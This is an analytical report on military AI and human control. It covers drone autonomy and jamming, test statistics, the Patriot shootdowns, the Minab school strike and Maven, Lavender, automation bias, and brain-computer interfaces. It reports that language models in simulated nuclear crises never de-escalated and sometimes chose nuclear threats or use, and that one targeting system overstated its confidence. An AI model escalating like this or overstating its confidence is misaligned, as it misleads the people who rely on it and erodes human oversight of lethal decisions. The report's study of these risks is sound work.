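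CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed, so a unit would need a quarter to a third as many drones per hit. Pilots, who have become prime targets, could also work further from the front or without any link to the drone.

The pilot calls off an attack over the same link that jamming cuts. A drone that keeps flying while jammed cannot receive a stop order, and a drone without an antenna can never receive one. A force could program its drones to turn back whenever they lose contact, but then the enemy could turn them all back by jamming the link.

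On many drones, a pilot picks the target and software steers the last stretch. CSIS says that advances have extended the range at which the software can recognise a target from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, 1 kilometre in 36 and 2 kilometres in 72. If jamming cuts the link as soon as the drone locks on, a longer range leaves more time in which a child could walk up to the target and nobody could stop the attack.

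Armies can avoid jamming without making drones autonomous. Both armies in Ukraine also steer drones through fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers cannot affect. The pilot keeps control to the end of the flight, but the drone has a shorter range and the cable can snag or break.

Links also fail without enemy interference. In August 2025, a global outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen US Navy drone boats adrift off California for almost an hour, Jeans (2026) reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX*. In a safety report on tests that April, the Navy had already found that Starlink performed poorly when operators controlled many vehicles at once. Drifting was fairly safe in a test area, but in battle it would have made the boats easy targets, which gives a navy a reason to let them keep operating without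 a link.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon passes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)^300

If an autonomous weapon failed in 1% of uses, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. After 300 clean trials, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. (This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.) But a rate of 1% would still mean about 100 failures in 10,000 uses.

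The true failure rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure in 10,000 uses. A single failure among the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that conditions in the field resemble those in the tests. If the army ran every trial in summer, but a tenth of its 10,000 uses are in snow, where the weapon fails half the time, those uses alone will produce 500 failures. Each software update also changes the weapon, so earlier test results may no longer apply. An army that updates its recognition software every month, as fighting in Ukraine may require, can rerun old trials in simulation, but it won't have time for thousands of new flights.

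Testers cannot solve the problem by inspecting the code. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous checking can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which at those rates would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably never matter, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

Scharre notes that complex autonomous systems may behave predictably and safely in most conditions. Their operators, however, lack confidence about where those conditions end.

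### Operational risk and normal accidents

Scharre's account of risk starts from two abilities on the checklist, predicting what a system will do, including when it will fail, and intervening when it fails. The risk of using the system depends on how likely its operators are to lose control and how much damage could follow.

He calls the second quantity damage potential, the harm a faulty weapon could do before someone corrects it or it stops. This depends on its armament and targets, its speed, its reach, how much ammunition it carries and how long intervention takes. Applied to a whole fleet with limited ammunition, the earlier calculation (rate multiplied by stopping time) gives a rough worst case:

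wrongful attacks ≤ number of weapons × the smaller of (ammunition per weapon) and (attacks per minute × minutes to stop)

If 50 armed vehicles with eight missiles each had the same fault and each fired twice a minute, they could make 300 wrongful attacks in the three minutes headquarters needed to stop them. If headquarters could not reach them, they could make 400. If a person had to approve every shot and recognised the error after each vehicle's first, the number would fall to 50.

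Scharre values a human in the loop as a fail-safe because a person may not prevent the first mistake but can prevent many of the later ones. Human crews also make mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one at once. Identical copies of a program can, and Scharre warns that a hidden flaw or a successful hack could turn large numbers of weapons on their own side.

By the same calculation, some autonomous weapons seem fairly low-risk. A munition such as the Harpy can attack the wrong target only once, because it destroys itself in the attack. A reusable drone with the same sensor and software could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. The degree of autonomy alone is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a weapon is.

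Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact in new ways.

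Researchers who study "high reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, reply that some groups run dangerous systems for years with few accidents. They credit constant training, backup arrangements and a readiness among junior staff to report problems. This evidence counts against reading Perrow as predicting frequent disasters. He argues that accidents will happen eventually but gives no rate, which a force needs when deciding whether to buy a weapon. His theory is more useful for identifying which weapons to distrust. A network of radars, launchers and aircraft has far more parts that can interact than a lone munition over open sea.

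### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system, which defends against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March it hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, and on 2 April it hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were very broad because they had to cover many kinds of missile from around the world. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power. Most of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

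The crew had about a minute to decide, which was enough time to stop the attack, but they had little reason to think they should. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

A US Defense Science Board task force reported on both shootdowns and on Patriot's success against nine ballistic missiles. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that air defence units shared too little information. Crews ran the system largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack better than skies full of allied aircraft. The task force called for more human involvement.

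It also pointed to how many chances there were for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over a force with 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every sortie, there would have been nearly 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three shootdowns. The real number was certainly lower. But to demonstrate even that error rate, testers would have needed about three million trials without a misidentification.

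The loss of the Tornado fits Perrow's theory well, since a dead transponder, missing radios, broad criteria and a short deadline combined to cause it. *Machine Failing* (2024), whose cases include the 2003 shootdowns, argues that theories of accidents neglect how armed forces acquire software, which they often leave to contractors, with little input from the people who will use it. The two explanations are compatible, because engineers had chosen the broad criteria long before the crew saw the Tornado on their screens.

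### The capsized support boat

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned US Navy vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

A Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when DefenseScoop asked, for *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, whether it came from a person or a technical fault. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* says a person sent the command. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, cites an unnamed source with direct knowledge of the matter, who attributed the accident to a mixture of software failures and human error,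 including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software.

The same source gave the same explanation for a collision that happened a few weeks later. While officials were trying to fix the software on a stalled drone boat, another drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software.

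The accidents show that operators can lose control of a vessel before it begins its mission. Neither boat selected a target, so the accidents are not evidence of whether a machine can tell a warship from a ferry. A physical switch that disabled the engine during towing would probably have prevented the first accident, regardless of who or what sent the command. The Navy responded with a safety stand-down and additional procedures. Despite these setbacks, US forces had used three drone boats to strike a naval base in Iran by late July 2026, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026).

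### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and a forensic team concluded that operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station, where it picked its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, The New York Times).

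The hardware is the best-established part of this account. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers and cameras, but no antennas, in Molniya drones that had struck the city. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. The public has to rely on Ukrainian officials for information about that drone.

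The claim that the drone chose its own target depends on more inference. The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have steered it by radio, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that it could still have followed a programmed route. Terrain images stored on the minicomputer show how it could have navigated. The strongest evidence is the code, which officials say showed that the drone had been trained on objects such as propane tanks. The code shows what the drone could do, but neither the code nor the point of impact, a wall, establishes whether it chose a target in its last seconds.

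Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Self-targeting drones may have killed people before. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* reports that, according to the head of a Ukrainian drone maker, ten of its quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in a single test about two years earlier.

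Even if the investigators are right about everything, Russia may not have lost control of the drone. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 attacks on petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July and called them deliberate, according to WTOP News' *Rusia y Ucrania tienen otro frente de batalla* (2026). If so, the drone went roughly where its operators wanted, and its clearest malfunction was hitting the wall. A better drone might have hit the propane tanks and killed more people. The operators did give up the chance to see who was there and call off the attack, though nothing suggests they would have used it.

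### The case for automated weapons

Armed forces have long used automated weapons without constant disasters. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes autonomy in lethal systems as half a century old. Patriot and Aegis, which defends US warships, follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can in principle trace why an input led to a particular output. This traceability helped investigators identify the criteria that had misclassified the Tornado after it was shot down.

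The record is good evidence for weapons of this kind when they are used in the same way. A ship's defences mostly face fast objects coming straight at it over open water, and the crew is on board to switch the defences off. A drone that searches a city for shapes it learned from images has few of these advantages. ARI itself says the novelty is in the underlying technology.

CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook the larger process in which armed forces use them, which includes checks before launch. It judges that the feared scenarios pose little real risk to civilians and friendly troops. This is a fair response to fears of a weapon roaming freely, but the checks protect people only if planners can predict what the weapon will do after launch, and the arithmetic of testing limits how sure they can be.

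Armed forces also have their own reasons to want predictable weapons. No commander wants a drone that may attack its own side. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons set out to minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. This self-interest is strongest when the weapon operates near a force's own troops. It gives much less protection to civilians in an enemy city such as Zaporizhzhia, where Ukraine says Russia has been testing its autonomous drones since May.

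Kramer reports that some experts even want to require AI in weapons, because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit. The argument is persuasive if an autonomous drone replaces an artillery barrage on the same street, but much weaker if it replaces a drone with a working video link, whose pilot might have noticed a student running from the petrol station.

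## How AI targeting software weakens human checks

The drone in Zaporizhzhia had no link through which anyone could have called off its attack. Decision-support systems only propose targets, so people can still stop an attack. But an officer who has a minute to approve a target and sees only a summary of the evidence may be unable to tell that the summary is wrong.

### What the software takes in and shows

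The best-known of these systems is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes for the Pentagon. Military Times reports that it combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in a single display. It has more than 150 data inputs, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Maven classifies objects, ranks possible targets and recommends weapons, and staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026) reports in Semafor that this cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

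An officer might see a symbol on a map, the label "naval headquarters", a priority number and a suggested missile. The label might rest on last week's satellite image or on a database entry that someone typed in 2012. If the screen doesn't show the source, the officer has to open the underlying record to find it, and officers will open fewer records as the list of targets grows.

Maven also contains a language model, Anthropic's Claude, and published accounts disagree about what it did in the 2026 war against Iran. Albergotti writes that it scans and summarises documents. The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report, says that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Military Times says it ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes, while The Decoder's *The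 US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Claude's role affects how much checking is left to people. A lawyer can compare a summary with the original document, but a lawyer who receives a finished justification may only look for mistakes in it and not ask whether the building is a lawful target.

The public figures on Maven's accuracy are old, and the system may have improved since. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures measure how well it recognises objects in images, which is a different task from checking a building already on a target list. An experimental Air Force system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in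 2021 but reported 90% confidence, which would have misled a reviewer who relied on that score.

### How long each target gets

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. If staff had done all the reviewing in that time, the time for each target would have been

time per target = number of teams × time available ÷ number of targets

One team working through 1,000 targets in 24 hours has 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams dividing the same targets have about 29 minutes for each. To spend four hours on each target, a headquarters would need 167 teams.

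This calculation illustrates the pressure but does not measure what happened. Analysts prepare many targets long before a war. Albergotti reports that the United States has compiled its list over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise it. He adds that reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the final 24 to 48 hours. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, says staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Twenty teams with three days would have had nearly an hour and a half per target. Nobody outside the military knows how many teams there were, or whether they spent as long on a former barracks as on a missile site.

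Speed increases the number of mistakes in two ways:

wrong targets approved = number of targets × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers miss

Suppose 1% of the targets the software proposes are wrong. If staff review 100 targets and miss a fifth of the wrong ones, they will approve 0.2 wrong targets on average. If the list grows to 1,000 and staff, now rushed, miss three-fifths of the wrong ones, they will approve six. Mistaken approvals rise thirtyfold when the list grows tenfold, even though the software is just as accurate.

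*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". He also thinks leaders have mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for progress towards victory. US and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets within a month. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces in November.

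### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March but had not published its findings by late November, O'Connor reports. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, said the inquiry had been all but complete for months, though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg it was still going on. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

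Counts of the dead differ. Minab's prosecutor announced in April that 156 people had died, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, and Iranian officials told The New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died. The US government has not confirmed any figure. An Iranian-American journalist objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* that all the numbers came from the Iranian authorities. Human Rights Watch (2026), however, matched some names on lists of the dead with names on body bags and caskets.

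The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and US records still classified it as military. But The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. It had blue and pink walls, a sports field and three public entrances. Reuters found that it also had its own website.

In 2019, a US intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital tool. According to The Decoder, the tool wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

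They also relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited by The Free Press Journal. Images that old would date from about 2019, but a commercial image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Either the military's images were older than reported, or nobody looked closely enough to recognise a school. In the second case, newer images might not have helped.

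*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the final days. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the administration had demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Maven cut much of the staff work of listing proposed targets from hours to minutes. Senior Pentagon officials also pressed Centcom to supply targets quickly, according to a CNN report relayed in Asharq Al-Awsat's *قادة أميركيون تجاهلوا تحذيرات استخباراتية قبل ضربة أصابت مدرسة في إيران*.

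Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that the data needed rechecking, and that commanders set them aside, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, so many fixed sites kept their old entries. Common Dreams reports that two of the sources said the commanders acted out of "expediency".

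Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Reviews by the command's civilian-harm team had become routine, but the team had been cut to one person and did not review the site. Bloomberg could not establish whether a review would have saved the school. The United Nations mission that later examined the strike found reasonable grounds to consider it a war crime.

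The missiles seem to have hit their intended target. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, says that the building was on the list and that planners may have mistaken it for a military site. Bloomberg mentions two missiles and Just Security describes three strikes, but neither suggests that a missile meant for the base went astray. The US Navy could hit a particular building from hundreds of kilometres away, but it did not know that this one was full of children.

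### Whether people or software were to blame

In the first weeks, officials mostly blamed people. The preliminary inquiry found that Centcom officers created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. He argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school.

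Armed forces have made such errors without AI. In 1999, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three people.

By September, officials involved in the inquiry had told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with old intelligence, haste and missing civilian-harm checks. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, and added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

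These accounts are compatible. The record had been wrong for years, and the over-reliance would explain only why nobody corrected it before the attack. No public evidence shows that Maven misidentified the building or selected it without human involvement. Palantir may well be right that the software did what the contract required. But if officers checked less because they believed Maven was checking for them, introducing it weakened the review, even without a fault in the code.

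In CNN's account, commanders ignored the machine rather than trusting it too much. They dismissed alerts about old data because they were in a hurry. It is unclear from the reports whether the alerts appeared in Maven or in a separate system. If the system was separate, some officers may have been waiting for a warning from Maven that others had already dismissed there.

A long chain of reviewers offers less protection than it seems to if they all share one assumption. US targets normally pass intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders. Suppose each of these five would overlook a wrongly labelled school 20% of the time. If their checks were independent, the chance that all five would miss it would be

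0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000

If the last four reviewers accept the first one's label, the chance is 1 in 5. The real chain was probably somewhere in between. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage, which suggests that later reviewers had little new evidence for questioning it.

Better software could supply some of that evidence. The Decoder mentions automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to examine. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and look for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's claim that AI could prevent such errors, but it also gives officers more reason to leave the checking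 to Maven.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies current military tasks. He cares less about whether a human or a machine makes the decision than about whether anyone examines the results afterwards. By that standard, leaving the inquiry unpublished is a problem, because other armed forces that use similar software cannot learn from it.

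### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army has used targeting software on a large scale in Gaza, but the most serious claims about it rest on anonymous witnesses. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said that at its peak the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

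The officers told Abraham that the army had manually checked a sample of several hundred people and found Lavender correct about 90% of the time. The army then allowed staff to treat the system's output much like an order. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10% of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list should not have been there. The number of people wrongly attacked could differ, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and the error rate may have changed after the sample. But confirming that the target was a man would catch very few of the errors. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers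 or people who had the same name as a militant, and most of these were presumably men.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the army's additional restrictions. The public can't settle this dispute, because the army has released neither the system's output nor records of how long analysts spent reviewing it. Even if the army's description is accurate, a plain database can still seriously mislead reviewers, as the Minab case shows.

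The army has been more open about the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In 2023 the army said on its website that the system helped it produce targets quickly, by extracting intelligence automatically and using it to make recommendations to an analyst. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that year that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the machine produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. He said the army attacked half of them.

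Kochavi's figures measure how fast the army could find targets, but not how well anyone checked them. A longer list could reduce harm to civilians if planners used the extra targets as alternatives and chose those with fewer people nearby, but in a war they are usually under pressure to strike more targets.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It produces errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. The Centcom staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data may have made an error of omission.

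*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a laboratory experiment in which students performed a simulated flight task. All of them had instruments that showed what was happening, and some also had a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for those without it. Some students also followed the aid's wrong advice when the instruments contradicted it.

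Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) is the largest study of automation bias in security decisions. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, then could change it after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Reliance also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the aid was said to be.

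If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could make matters worse by moving them from suspicion of AI to overconfidence in it. But the participants were members of the public, and no one could die if they misidentified an aircraft. The study also compared people who knew different amounts about AI, which does not show how training would change any one person's behaviour.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tried to make the stakes feel more real in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments with more than 500 people in total, participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then decided from memory whether to fire a missile at one of them. A robot commented on their choice, disagreeing at random. Participants changed their minds in most cases when it disagreed, and their accuracy dropped substantially.

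This is strong evidence that people under uncertainty will defer to worthless advice. It probably overstates the danger for trained staff, because the task was designed to be hard and participants had no other source to consult. A targeting officer can telephone an imagery analyst, if there is time. Other experiments have found that people also make the opposite mistake, abandoning a useful algorithm after seeing it err, even when it still does better than they do. After bombing a school because of a bad record, headquarters staff may for a while distrust their software more than they should.

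Automation bias would be more dangerous if leaders took advice from language models in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but no model chose to withdraw or make concessions, and deadlines changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against other models but won 75% of those with a time limit. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and gave the same answer in all five repeat runs on only 43% of prompts. Someone who asked only once would not know whether asking again would bring different advice. Neither study shows how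 a real headquarters would behave. Payne's 21 games are few once divided by opponent and deadline, and Jensen and colleagues made the models pick from a fixed list of options that had no correct answer. In both studies the models decided alone, so the results don't show how often a human leader would have followed their advice.

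## Neurotechnology and control over the soldier's own decisions

An officer sees the output of targeting software on a screen, and so always has a moment, however short, to disagree with it. Neurotechnology can remove that moment, because a device that reads a soldier's brain may act before the soldier has decided anything, and a device that stimulates the brain may change what the soldier decides. Armed forces still use very little neurotechnology, so there is less evidence about it than about drones or targeting software, and much of the debate concerns devices that nobody has built.

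### From brain signal to command

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity, filters the recording, classifies it and issues a command. *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version of the first three steps. In the study, 71 people watched rapid series of images while electroencephalography (EEG) measured the voltage at 64 electrodes on each person's scalp 1,000 times a second. Software removed slow drifts and fast electrical noise, then cut the recording into one-second pieces, each starting when an image appeared. A classifier trained on labelled examples estimated whether the person had just seen a target. A military device could use that estimate to mark a spot on a map or, in principle, to fire a gun.

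The signal is faint and messy. The images in this trial appeared ten times a second, so each one-second piece of the signal overlapped with the next nine images. Electrodes inside the skull pick up a clearer signal, but a surgeon has to implant them. Gielas pointed out on the ICRC's blog in 2025 that the software in military BCIs has to interpret sometimes ambiguous brain activity, which leaves room for doubt about what the user intended.

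An active BCI responds to something the user does on purpose, such as imagining a right-hand movement. A reactive BCI picks up the brain's response to something the user sees or hears. Most target-detection trials rely on the P300, a wave that typically peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after the person sees a rare item they are looking for. The user does not press a button. In the experiment behind *EEGFaceSem* (2026), a set of EEG recordings, participants only had to "mentally note" matching images, and the response appeared between 250 and 600 milliseconds after each one. Passive BCIs monitor states such as fatigue without the user doing anything.

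Other devices send energy into the brain. In deep brain stimulation, implanted electrodes deliver a current, while transcranial devices work through the skull with electricity, magnetic fields or ultrasound. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer for UNIDIR (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), lists alertness, concentration and memory among the functions that armies might hope to improve this way. Some devices both read and stimulate. A two-way prosthetic arm, for example, moves when its owner thinks of moving it and sends back a sense of how hard it is gripping.

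### What exists so far

People with implants have controlled computers for years. In one pilot study, an implant let its user control a mouse cursor over 1,000 days (Tennison and Moreno, *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, 2012). Drone control by healthy people is less well documented. In late September 2026, an operator in Manchester reportedly flew three small commercial drones with an EEG headband made by the start-up NeuroDoctrine (Nexithon Technologies, *NeuroDoctrine flew three drones with a thought. The test file is empty*, 2026). Adjusting the headband to a new user takes about six hours. The company claims 98% accuracy and more than 500 machines per operator, but has published no test data for either figure.

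Several governments are funding more ambitious work. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called N3 to build a BCI that able-bodied troops could use without surgery. Geo News' *Pentagon's 'mind control' program EXPOSED* reports that a team was beginning tests on people at the time of the last published update, and that DARPA now lists the programme as complete. The article is sensational, and leaves open whether the military uses the result or has abandoned it. Alona Barnea, who heads the neurotechnology department in the Israeli defence ministry's research directorate, gave an interview for Ynetnews' *Flying drones with your eyes*. Her unclassified projects include systems that people control with their eye muscles. Over the next decade, her team also hopes to build "digital twins" of senior commanders, AI systems that would imitate how a particular person decides,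 partly from maps of that person's brain activity.

No public account shows that an armed force has fielded a BCI that controls weapons. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe military neurotechnology as in its "very early stages", with much of the research still in laboratories in a few countries. According to the introduction to Gielas's post, the United States and China are field-testing BCIs. Both statements can be true, since DARPA tested a BCI outdoors by 2012, but a system in field tests is still far from being a weapon in service. In July 2026, BAE Systems unveiled a new helmet display for fighter pilots who will command drones (Sampson, 2026, *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*).

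Drugs are the only brain-altering technology that armed forces have used widely. Enemark recounts in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* that Britain's Royal Air Force gave crews Benzedrine, an amphetamine, in the Second World War. The US Air Force authorised a similar drug in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a reactive BCI screens 10,000 images, of which 100 show a target. It catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other images:

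100 × 0.90 = 90 true alarms

9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false alarms

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. The device also misses 10 targets, so it makes 505 errors in 10,000 images, and its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. Most of the alarms are false because images without a target outnumber those with one by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the larger group produces far more false alarms than true ones.

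Targets are usually more common than this in laboratory trials. They made up about 4% of the images in Li and colleagues' trial and 6% in *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI* (2025), where one task was to find civil and non-civil aircraft in satellite images. The table assumes the same hypothetical device throughout and varies the share of targets. Its last three columns are calculations, not results from the trials.

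| Share of images with a target | True alarms per 10,000 images | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29%, as in *EEGFaceSem* | 2,571 | 357 | 88% |
| 6%, as in *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI* | 540 | 470 | 53% |
| 4%, as in Li and colleagues | 360 | 480 | 43% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 500 | 0.2% |

A sentry watching an empty desert is near the bottom of the table. Designers can't easily avoid the problem, because the P300 is a brain response to rare things. According to *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting*, it appears when targets make up a low enough share of the images, around 10%. The EEGFaceSem recordings show the response at 29%, so the limit is not strict.

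DARPA's results look far better. Its Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System combined a 120-megapixel camera, software that picked out possible threats and an operator wearing an EEG cap. DARPA's own account, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012), says the camera and software alone gave 810 false alarms an hour. With the operator and cap added, there were five an hour, and the system recognised 91% of targets. Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* (2012) puts the recognition rate of more traditional camera systems at 53%.

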